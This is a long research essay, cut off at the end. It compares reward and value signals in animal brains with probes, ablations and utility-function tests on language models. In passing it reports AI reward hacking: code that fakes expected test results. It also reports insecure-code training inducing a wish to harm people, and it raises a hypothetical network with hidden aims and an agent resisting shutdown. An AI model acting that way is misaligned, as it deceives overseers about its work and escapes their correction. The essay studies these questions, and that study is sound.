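Dopamine neurons differ in their activity. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024) reports recordings from 44 reward-responsive dopamine neurons in normal rats. Only 13 fired significantly more after an unexpected reward, and 7 fired significantly less when an expected reward failed to come. The group as a whole shifted in the predicted directions, but at least 24 neurons showed neither effect clearly when considered individually. Dudhabhate and Costa note that activity patterns also vary with where the neurons project. Activity matches the formula most clearly in neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum.

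Even these neurons sometimes depart from the formula. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine release climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the formula predicts no error in that case. A small change to the model can account for this. If the animal's estimate of value rises more and more steeply as it nears the reward, each step produces a larger positive error than the one before.

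Other findings are harder to explain as reward prediction errors. Dopamine neurons respond when an experimenter swaps an expected reward for a different one of similar size, and dopamine contributes to learning that involves no reward, such as learning that one neutral cue follows another. Rival theories hold that dopamine signals how noticeable an event is, what causes what, or errors in many kinds of prediction. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), part of the apparent learning signal may reflect the ongoing regulation of behaviour, but recent work has complicated the prediction-error account without overturning it. Dudhabhate and Costa are less confident in the account and expect the field either to improve it substantially or to abandon it.

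This dispute matters less for locating value than it might seem. In simple reward tasks, many dopamine neurons behave much as the formula predicts, and laboratories have replicated this across species and recording methods. But a burst of dopamine doesn't always mean that something was better than expected, so researchers can't infer value from a recording without knowing what else surprised the animal.

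### The circuits that decide what is rewarding

A prediction error requires a reward to compare with the prediction, so something has to determine what counts as a reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that the brain has something like a reward function, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. He thinks all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from this function.

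People who hold this view distinguish a steering subsystem (the hypothalamus, the brainstem and some connected regions) from a learning subsystem (the cortex and other regions that learn). Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the cortex to a neural network before training and the steering subsystem to a fairly fixed set of rules built in by evolution.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, find support for this division in recent atlases of the cells in the mouse brain. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, even though the cortex has so many neurons and does such varied things. Their explanation is that a general-purpose learning system can grow by adding more copies of the same few units, whereas each innate drive or reflex needs its own circuit, which the genome has to specify.

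They also cite more direct evidence. Stimulating particular groups of cells in these regions can make rodents thirsty, itchy, nauseous or desperate for air, or produce something like the experience of social isolation. Some people have felt despair or shame when doctors stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus.

The experiments on thirst and nausea are much better evidence for innate rewards than the variety of cells is. Chen and Macosko point out that swallowing requires specialised circuits too, and a circuit that coordinates the throat muscles needn't reward anything. The claim about justice is also much more speculative than the claim about thirst. But most of this section's argument depends only on evolution having built some sources of reward into the animal in predictable places.

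### The program that computes a language model's reward

In pretraining, a program shows the model some text and compares its prediction of the next token with the token that actually follows. It then computes a loss, which is lower for better predictions:

loss = −ln P(the actual next token)

If the next token is "Seattle" and the model gave it a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39. If the model gave it 80%, the loss is 0.22. The program works out how to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, changes all the weights slightly, and moves on to more text.

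In reinforcement learning during post-training, separate code scores the model's answers, for example by checking a number against an answer key or running a second network that estimates how much people would like the answer. The training program turns the scores into advantages and uses them to change the model's weights. The model ordinarily doesn't receive the loss in pretraining or the reward in reinforcement learning as an input, so these numbers affect it only through changes to its weights.

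Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and nothing needs to compute a reward. A user who writes "well done" is adding text, which may change the next reply but not the weights. A company can still run a reward model alongside its assistant to pick the best of several answers, or collect users' ratings for later training, but in both cases the code that computes the reward is outside the model.

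Byrnes expects the source code of a brain-like AI to have a "reward function slot", and the code that trains language models by reinforcement learning already has one. Developers can read this reward function, which nobody can do for an animal, and they can rewrite it before the next training run. Evolution takes far longer to change an animal's reward circuits. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Climate change has shifted the plants' growth so that it no longer coincides with the migration, which still follows day length.

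### Losing the map and the running signal

Knowing where reward signals usually occur helps neuroscientists decide where to place an electrode. In mammals, most of the relevant dopamine neurons sit in two adjacent parts of the midbrain, the substantia nigra pars compacta and the ventral tegmental area. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes how the first projects to the dorsal striatum and the second mainly to the ventral striatum. The ventral striatum is also one of the two regions where Bartra and colleagues found that activity rose with subjective value in human brain scans. Even honey bees have a similar learning signal, though it uses octopamine instead of dopamine.

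Networks have no such map. The numbering of units in a layer is arbitrary, since someone could shuffle the units and rearrange the weights to match without changing the network's behavior. If two laboratories each train a model from scratch, there is no reason to expect unit 1,517 in one to resemble unit 1,517 in the other. Models further trained from the same base model are an exception, because they start with the same weights.

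The map of the brain is less helpful for finding learned values than innate ones. The genome can fix the position of a circuit for thirst, but it can't specify which cortical neurons will come to represent a particular friend or a favourite restaurant, because the brain learns about those from experience. Researchers looking for learned values in a brain know roughly which region to search but not which neurons, so their problem is more like that of finding values in a network.

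Researchers also lose a reward signal that runs alongside behaviour. In an animal, they can record behaviour and, at the same time, a signal related to what the animal is learning from the result. This signal provides some evidence about value besides the animal's choices, evidence that Hayden and Niv complained was missing. The monkeys in the gambling study made no choices during the recordings, but the researchers still needed earlier choices to measure how much the juice was worth, so dopamine isn't a fully independent measure of value.

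A finished language model has no reward signal for researchers to record. Developers can partly make up for this by saving every reward from training, along with copies of the model from different stages. With these records, which outsiders rarely have, they could see which behaviour each reward strengthened in far more detail than anyone could for an animal.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

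In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reading the reward code would not settle what goals a model has. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward. Turner thinks that reinforcement learning won't normally produce such agents.

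His argument depends on how reward changes a network. Suppose an agent approaches a pizza because of the smell, eats it and gets a reward. The update strengthens whatever led to that behaviour, in this case a response to the smell. This works even if the agent has no representation of the reward. The CoinRun agent's designers, for example, rewarded it for reaching the coin, and it learned to go right.

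One reply is that the argument covers only some kinds of reinforcement learning. Turner later added a note limiting it to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which don't plan with a model of the world. An agent that predicts the reward from each plan and carries out the best one does choose its actions for the reward it predicts. *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes the human brain as a form of model-based reinforcement learning, so Turner's argument may apply better to many networks than to people.

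Another reply is specific to language models, which have been trained on a great deal of text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes reasons about how to score well, and does score well, training could strengthen that reasoning. A new game-playing agent has no concept of reward, so early training has no such reasoning to strengthen. Turner has since accepted the point about language models and considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

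A language model can cheat on a coding task and get a high reward by writing code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem. It might be aiming at reward, at passing the tests, or at appearing to have finished, and all three aims would produce the same code. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to offer the model choices in which the aims conflict. The reward code is therefore a useful source of hypotheses about what a model pursues, but each hypothesis needs testing on the model.

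### "Value neurons" in a language model

Language models are not designed with a reward circuit, but training could have produced something that works like one. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in several models. They use "neuron" to mean one number in a model's hidden state, the list of activations that each layer passes to the next.

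Their value neurons come from a probe that estimates the chance that the model will get a problem right:

V(s) = P(the final answer is correct | the text so far)

The probe is a small two-layer network that reads the model's hidden state. Xu and colleagues train it with TD learning, changing only the probe's weights. As the model writes an answer, training moves each of the probe's estimates towards the next one, and the last towards the actual result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then rank the neurons by the total size of the probe's weights on them and discard the lowest-ranked. The probe works about as well with less than 1% of the neurons, and these are the value neurons.

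Xu and colleagues test the probe on the question alone, before the model has written anything. Across four models and two sets of problems, it scores 0.67 on average, meaning that it rates a question the model goes on to answer correctly above one it gets wrong about 67% of the time. Asking the models how confident they are scores 0.52, barely better than guessing. But the length of the question scores 0.62, and for one model it does better than the probe on both sets. The comparison also slightly favors the probe, because Xu and colleagues report its score at whichever level of pruning worked best. The probe's estimates are better at the end of an answer, where they mostly score above 0.8.

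Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created these neurons. Xu and colleagues trained separate probes on a base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and on two models that other developers had made from it by reinforcement learning. The base model shares roughly 44% of its top 1% of neurons with each of the others, when chance would give about 1%. So models that share a base have something like a conserved anatomy, and whatever the probe finds was largely there after pretraining. This makes sense, since a model would predict text about mathematics better if it could tell whether a solution was going well.

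### What happens without them

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model relies on these neurons by setting the top 1% in a single layer to zero and giving the model MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model, one of the two trained by reinforcement learning, normally gets 75.2% right. For comparison, they also zeroed random neurons, neurons from a similar probe they had trained to predict the next token, and neurons chosen by Wanda, a method for finding the parts of a network that matter most to its output.

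| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

These are very large effects for so few neurons. Xu and colleagues also tested the layer 2 neurons on other tasks, including two sets of questions that only require recalling a fact:

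| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues think this suggests that the neurons may be specifically related to reward. The effect may instead arise because reasoning problems need longer answers, which give small amounts of damage more chances to ruin them. Suppose the ablation gives each token a 1 in 500 chance of containing a fatal mistake. A 400-token answer would then avoid one only 45% of the time, compared with 98% for a ten-token answer. Comparing long and short answers that require similar reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

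They call the results preliminary and name two confounds. A probe trained on a fresh batch of answers might pick out different neurons. The chosen neurons may also overlap with the few that have extremely large activations, and zeroing one of those can disrupt a model regardless of what that neuron encodes. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) traced such outliers in the last layer of many language models to a simple heuristic of predicting frequent words. The rest of the layer has to counteract this heuristic when a rarer word is appropriate. An outlier of this kind would strongly affect a model's output while having nothing to do with reward.

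Xu and colleagues ran controls for this in layer 2. Zeroing neurons chosen for their massive activations left accuracy at 76.0%, and zeroing "rogue dimensions", a related kind of outlier, reduced it to 65.8%. Both figures are well above 37.0%, so large activations probably don't explain the whole effect in that layer. The most dramatic result, an accuracy of 1.2%, came from layer 5, where they ran no such control and did not test factual recall. Accuracy that low could easily mean that the model no longer writes sensible answers. Xu and colleagues say that an independent preregistered replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results, and they leave both confounds for future work.

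### The chance of success and the worth of success

Even if every confound were harmless, the value neurons would still measure something different from what neuroeconomists mean by value. In these experiments, every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, so the expected reward is the probability of being right. The probe would therefore give a high value to a task the model is almost certain to get right, even if the model would never choose that task when offered an alternative.

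Platt and Glimcher varied both the size of a monkey's reward and its probability to see whether neurons tracked each. The language-model experiments vary only the probability. A fairer test would separate a model's chance of success from its preference, for example by offering it a choice between an easy task that it usually avoids and a hard one that it usually picks. A probe should score the easy task higher if it measures confidence and the hard task higher if it measures subjective value.

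The ablations are also better evidence that value neurons contribute to a model's competence than to its preferences. Zeroing these neurons made a model worse at mathematics, but nobody has shown that it would change which problems the model chose to work on. Disrupting the orbitofrontal cortex, by contrast, made monkeys choose differently, or less consistently, between juices.

### "Dopamine neurons" and prediction errors

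To find the neurons they call dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues divide an answer into paragraphs. From the end of each paragraph, they have the model finish the answer several times and count how many attempts succeed. If 8 of 10 attempts succeed from the end of one paragraph and 3 of 10 from the end of the next, the later paragraph has a prediction error of about −0.5. They train another small probe to predict these errors from the activations, averaged over each paragraph, and again find that a few neurons carry most of the information.

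One of these neurons, number 1,517 in layer 5, peaks at a crucial step in some of Xu and colleagues' examples and dips at a mistake in others. The overall relationship is fairly weak. Averaged across all layers, the rank correlation between predicted and actual errors is 0.281 for paragraphs where the chance of success changed by more than 0.3, and 0.152 when changes down to 0.1 are included. Still, when the researchers used the probe to choose among four possible next steps, three models got an average of 72.3% of the mathematics problems right, compared with 66.1% with random choice.

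A dopamine neuron in a monkey doesn't respond to a fully expected reward, but it does respond to the cue that predicted it. Xu and colleagues show a neuron in a language model responding to good and bad steps in reasoning, which is a looser match to this pattern. The activity of a neuron that detected mistakes would dip in the same places, whether or not the model had predicted success. Dopamine also helps change the connections in an animal's brain, whereas the language model's weights are fixed while it generates text. Xu and colleagues say that the biological names are an analogy of computational role and don't establish a biological correspondence.

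Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, come closer to a prediction error that affects learning, because they put the rewards in the prompt. They told Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, to earn as much reward as it could in a simple game with two moves per round, each left or right. The first move leads to an "apple" or "orange" state and earns nothing. The second earns a reward that depends on the state. To play well, the model has to give the first move credit for what the second one earns. Over 30 rounds it often found the best moves, although a smaller Llama model stayed at about chance.

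Demircan and colleagues compared the model's activations with the TD errors of a standard learning program fitted to the same choices. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each set of activations as a combination of a few features, and looked for features that followed these errors. The best match had a correlation of 0.58. Some of that correlation could be luck, because they picked the feature from many, but switching it off made the model play significantly worse and less like the learning program. Switching off the least correlated feature in the same layer did not make the model play less like the program.

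This is fairly good evidence that a language model can learn from prediction errors within a single conversation, with its weights unchanged. In *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, two macaques performed a similar two-step task, and neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex and the caudate encoded estimates of the value of their choices. The monkeys had their own reasons to work for a reward, whereas the points in Llama's game matter only because the model is prompted to seek them, and it could be prompted to avoid them instead.

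TD errors don't require rewards. Demircan and colleagues also gave Llama the names of points visited in a random walk around a graph of 15 points, with no rewards, and had it predict the next name. Its features again followed TD errors, this time in predictions of which points would come up later. Finding TD errors in a neural network is therefore weak evidence of a reward system. Similarly, a burst of dopamine is an uncertain sign of value because dopamine also plays a part in learning without reward.

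### What reward training attaches to

A reward that comes from outside may still affect something already inside the model. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models to move around a maze of emoji. They chose two emoji without pleasant or unpleasant associations, a ruler for reward and a card index for punishment. They then extracted one vector from the moves that led to reward and another from those that led to punishment.

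The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions and affected behavior unrelated to mazes. Steering with the punishment vector made a model describe itself more negatively, refuse more often, express less confidence and backtrack repeatedly in its reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Both vectors worked in models that had never encountered the maze, so the training seems to have used a direction that already existed. *How's it going*, a summary of the work on LessWrong, adds that the same axis distinguishes correct from incorrect answers in mathematics and general knowledge, even among answers of similar confidence.

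Han and colleagues interpret the axis as functional welfare, an estimate of how well or badly things are going relative to the system's goals. They don't claim that the model feels anything. The axis is closer to an evaluation than Xu's value neurons are, because it affects much more than success at a task. But most of the effects remained when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of the right moves, so the axis can't be specific to reward. The training also didn't clearly give the models a new preference for rulers. When asked about this under the LessWrong summary, its author said the results were unclear and that he didn't think the model "likes" the emoji outside the maze, though nobody had studied the question rigorously. Functional welfare also has to be measured against some set of goals, and a pretrained model can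 write as characters whose goals conflict.

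## Whether a pretrained language model has one utility function

Given the first lines of a vegetarian's restaurant review, a base model will probably go on to praise the lentils, and given a steak lover's review, it will praise the steak. A researcher can't infer the model's preferences from either continuation, because the model was trained only to predict what each writer would put next. An animal has one body to keep alive, so there is some reason for its choices between food, warmth and safety to fit together. There is no equally obvious reason for this among the choices of all the people a base model can write as.

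### Why predicting text gives no single aim

Suppose half of the people who write "Given the choice, I'd have" continue with "tea" and half with "coffee", and the earlier text can't be used to predict which. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69, compared with 1.20 for a model that gives "tea" 90% and "coffee" 10%. Training therefore pushes the model towards an even split, whereas someone who liked tea even slightly better would choose it every time.

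*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, develops this point. Human text records people with incompatible goals, who often pursue those goals badly. Many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, aren't anybody's choice. Janus accepts that one can trivially describe anything as maximising some utility function, but thinks such a function would summarise the training data poorly.

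Janus distinguishes the model, which is the simulator, from the characters it simulates, much as the laws of physics are distinct from the things they govern. A model trained to predict can simulate characters with any goals, limited only by its ability. It can write a villain and a detective in the same scene, and the villain's plan will fail if such plans usually fail in stories of that kind.

### Personas and the default assistant

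*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) describes a related account by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), who treat a language model's behavior in conversation as role-play. On this view the model has no single stable identity. It keeps a huge number of possible characters open at once, and the conversation narrows them down.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to post-training in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. If so, it would make sense to ask what this assistant prefers, just as one can ask what a character in a novel prefers, even if the question makes little sense for the network as a whole.

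Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from side effects of training. A model trained to write insecure code without being asked may also start to express a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen if the prompts in the same training examples ask for insecure code. A model that had only learned a coding habit should behave the same in both cases. The difference makes sense if training changes how the model represents the assistant's character, since sabotage suggests malice and following a request doesn't. Marks and colleagues also cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' activations that distinguishes the assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

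Other behaviour fits the theory less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly concluded in its reasoning that it does, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to simulate a plausible assistant and failed. They may be right, but this could explain nearly any strange behaviour, so such cases do little to test the theory.

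### One agent behind the personas

On the rival view, a single agent plays all the characters. *Simulators* attributes one version to Gwern, who has said that people who use such a model long enough come to think of it as an agent that cares only about role-playing. Janus replies that an agent that valued correct prediction should try to make text easier to predict and should resist being switched off. Pretraining doesn't encourage either behavior, because the model never acts on its predictions and so is never trained on their consequences.

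That reply is good for base models but weaker for chat models, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for text it wrote itself. Marks and colleagues leave open whether some agency lies outside the assistant. At one extreme, the network has its own aims and plays the assistant to serve them, which they illustrate with a masked monster. At the other, the network runs the assistant as an operating system would, without wanting anything.

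Gwern's role-player would have a single utility function, but it wouldn't help a neuroeconomist because it would rank performances by how well they fit the part. The role-player would have no preference between tea and coffee until it was given a character to play. The masked monster would have preferences about the world. Researchers could look for them in trade-offs, which should stay the same whichever persona is answering.

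### Three consistent personas, one inconsistent model

Suppose a prompt leaves open which of three people is writing, and the model treats them as equally likely. Ann ranks three options A, B, C. Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Each time a researcher asks the model to choose between two options, it answers as one of the three people.

| Pair on offer | Ann takes | Ben takes | Cara takes | Model's answers |
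|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A two thirds of the time |
| B or C | B | B | C | B two thirds of the time |
| C or A | A | C | C | C two thirds of the time |

Ann, Ben and Cara each have consistent preferences. But the model favours A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two to one, so no single ranking fits its preferences. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

These choices would still pass the test that Yu and colleagues gave to people with frontal damage, because P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) = 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the test's limit. The test allows a ranking to vary from moment to moment, as a model's ranking does when it switches between personas.

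A mixture of personas can also look like one chooser. If the model answers as Ann 60% of the time and as Ben and Cara 20% each, it might pick option A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. Ann's ranking of A, then B, then C predicts the model's usual answer to every question. But the percentages don't fit a single noisy scale, because A and C would be furthest apart on it and the model should pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

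Asking for all three choices in one conversation would be more informative. If the model first chooses B over A, it must be writing as Ben, and if it stays in character it will then choose B over C and C over A. If its answers varied only because of random noise around one ranking, the first answer would not help predict the others.

### Fitting a utility function to a chat model

The best-known evidence that language models have utility functions comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they preferred. Each model had to answer only "A" or "B", and did so 20 times for each pair, with the order of the options reversed half the time.

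Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a random-utility model, in which the worth of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is its variance. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the gap between two outcomes' average utilities, scaled by their variances, into a probability. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x 84% of the time. If x averages 2 instead, the model should choose it 98% of the time.

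The fit used 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, to describe choices on 8,965 pairs, and the researchers tested it on pairs they had left out. The fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 50.3% of the time for a program that answered at random. GPT-4o also gave its more frequent answer to a pair 90.3% of the time on average. A model that switched between Ann, Ben and Cara in equal shares would do so only about 67% of the time, so GPT-4o is clearly not switching between evenly matched personas with opposed tastes.

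Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models tended to have more coherent preferences. They used scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as a stand-in for scale, and these scores had a correlation of 0.76 with how well a utility function fitted a model's choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

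The paper also tests whether models value gambles as expected utility theory requires. If $100 has a utility of 2 and nothing has a utility of 0, an even chance of each should have a utility of 1. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps between a gamble's fitted utility and the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities (a correlation of −0.87). The gap also shrank when the gamble was an uncertain event, such as a coming election, and the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. This is some evidence that capable models aren't just applying the expected value formula from textbooks in their training data.

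This is much more order than one would expect from a model with no preferences. However, most of the experiments used only chat and instruction-tuned models, so the results describe the assistant and can't show that pretraining alone produces a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, which they attribute to overlapping pretraining data. Similar post-training could have the same effect, and separating these explanations would require testing base models.

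### Raising the stakes on one side

A utility function can fit one set of answers and fail when the questions change slightly. Ajayi and colleagues took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and expanded each into seven graded versions. "A human is happy for ten minutes" became the middle version, between a faint flicker of contentment and the most intense happiness the person has ever felt. They then posed choices between every version and the same 30 alternatives, 20 times each.

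A model that values each rung of a ladder above the one below should never choose a higher rung less often than a lower one against the same alternative. It fails the test for that ladder and alternative if the rate at which it chooses the rung falls at any step up the ladder. When the models compared two rungs directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, but on average they passed the test against outside alternatives only 59.5% of the time. For example, when GLM-4.5 had to choose between human happiness and saving one alligator from death, it twice chose happiness less often when there was more of it.

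The table gives pass rates for models tested both with and without reasoning (writing out their thoughts before answering).

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 (post-trained) | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning raised coherence scores a lot for the three GPT-5.4 models, made little difference for Opus and Nemotron, and was associated with a lower score for GLM. Size didn't predict coherence within the GPT-5.4 family, since Mini scored higher than the full model both with and without reasoning. This counts against the claim that coherence grows with scale, but developers often train small models to imitate large ones, so comparisons within a family are hard to interpret.

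The pass rate is also a rather crude measure. A model that always saves the alligator, however happy the human would be, passes every time because the rate at which it saves the human never falls. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus 4.6, which has the top score, has an unusually flat average curve.

A fall in the rate also doesn't always reveal a circular preference. Suppose rung 6 has an average utility of 1, the alligator has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The random-utility formula then predicts that the model will choose rung 6 over the alligator 84% of the time. If rung 7 has an average of 1.2 but a variance of 1.5, its rate is 80%, so the model fails the test even though it values rung 7 more. Only a fall from above 50% to below it contradicts the formula, because then the model usually takes rung 6 over the alligator and the alligator over rung 7, despite preferring rung 7 to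 rung 6. The pass rate treats both kinds of fall as failures. Many of the falls are probably large, since the models mostly gave the same answer on every trial.

Ajayi and colleagues found that an outcome's rung helped predict held-out choices for 95.1% of ladders. So the models respond to how good an outcome is, though less reliably than the fit in *Utility Engineering* suggests. Pass rates were lowest for religion and personal freedom and highest for life and species. The researchers suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text, as a mixture of personas would. But only one ladder was about religion and three were about personal freedom, so this is weak evidence.

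### Before and after post-training

The same study included one base model, GLM-4.5 Base, which passed 10.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained version without reasoning. Slides for *Incoherent Values?* present this as strong support for the view that base models are mixtures of personas and that post-training selects among them.

This is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers scored the two models differently. They used the base model's probabilities for the two answers but counted the chat model's actual answers. The base model fails if its probability drops from 0.512 to 0.509 between two rungs, while a chat model with the same drop could give the same answer 20 times on both rungs and pass. By the study's other measures, the base model did at least as well, with a statistically significant trend across the rungs in 87.4% of cases, compared with 79.1%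 for the chat model. Seven unrelated numbers would come out in rising order only once in 5,040 tries on average, so even 10.1% is far above chance.

A base model may fail a test of preferences because it hasn't learned to answer the questions. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a small base model asked to rate pieces of writing produced only zeros and tens. The paper does not treat differences between base and instruction-tuned models as effects of post-training, because that training also taught the models how to do the task.

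Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, avoid this problem by training base models to answer questions and express particular opinions at the same time. They collected survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently. They then fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on 11 versions of the data, with the share of Democratic answers rising from 0% to 100%. Among answers that matched one party or the other, the share that matched the Democrats ranged from 0% to 99% across the resulting models. The base model evidently had little effect on which party's answers the fine-tuned model gave.

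The trained models also exaggerated the majority view in their data. When 70% of the training answers came from one group, the model sided with that group more than 70% of the time on questions the training had covered. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data. The trained opinions carried over, more weakly, to questions the training hadn't covered. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning on balanced data brought a model back to the middle, but training on pairs of better and worse answers left much of the old preference in place.

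Liu and colleagues chose questions on which people disagree, so their results don't rule out stable preferences on matters where nearly all writers agree, such as pleasure over pain. Three other comparisons suggest that post-training has a large influence, though:

- In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), models built from the same base gave way to users on different questions after different post-training. The base model was the worst guide to where a finished model would give way. The exceptions were some models trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base, whose patterns the base sometimes predicted well.
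- *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares how models weigh cultural norms against personal preferences. Instruction tuning moved Llama and Qwen models towards personal preferences, and DeepSeek and Mistral models towards norms.
- *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. One would expect this if base models imitate a wide range of people and post-training narrows them to one character.

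### Allowing a neutral answer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the format contributed to this result, because it gave the model no way to call two options equal.

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but when a five-point scale offered "No preference" as the midpoint, it chose that in every comparison. They conclude that the model largely constructs its answers in response to the question format, as people sometimes seem to construct preferences when asked.

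Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this, because their method allows for indifference. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever option came first. It picked the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Always picking the first option therefore seems to reflect indifference when the model has to choose, and averaging over both orders turns it into a 50–50 split. This averaging also made utility functions fit better across many models.

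That accounts for indifference in general but not for the neutral answers about countries, where the forced choices formed a ranking. A defender could say that developers train assistants to deny valuing some lives above others, so the neutral answer is only polite and the forced choice reveals the real preference. It is equally possible that the neutral answer is the considered one and the forced choice picks up faint associations. The choices alone can't settle which reading is right. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they reproduced the pattern of unequal treatment but did not test the ten-to-one figure.

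Responses were similarly unstable in their other experiments. Reversing the order of the answers to survey questions, or having models reply with a number instead of words, often changed responses by more than the typical difference between countries. When models rated job applicants' cover letters, some ratings depended on whether the model was playing a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach.

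### Whether the preferences predict behaviour

If a utility function describes what a model is aiming at, it should predict what the model does when it isn't asked about its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues began to test this with open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

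In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five leading models' preferences between entities using two separate methods, and the results agreed closely. All five models gave donation advice in line with those preferences, and refused more often to recommend donating to entities they liked less. On a set of factual questions, two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity was involved, one showed the reverse, and two showed no significant difference. Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance on complex agentic tasks.

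Asking for donation advice is much like asking for an opinion, so it is the easiest of these tests to pass. The result for agentic tasks is harder to interpret. The stated preferences may have no influence there, or the assistant may have a stronger preference for doing its work properly, which would outweigh a mild preference for one client over another.

Medical decisions offer a more direct measure of a model's trade-offs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked models how likely various diagnoses were and what they would do, then worked out how bad each kind of error would have to be for those decisions to make sense. For example, a model that recommends treatment whenever the chance of disease is above 20% acts as if missing a case were four times as bad as treating a healthy person. Many models were coherent to some degree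 in this sense, but they had serious trouble describing the trade-offs their decisions implied and adopting different ones when a user asked them to. A researcher would therefore do better to infer a model's trade-offs from its decisions than to ask the model about them.

### One good fit and many contexts

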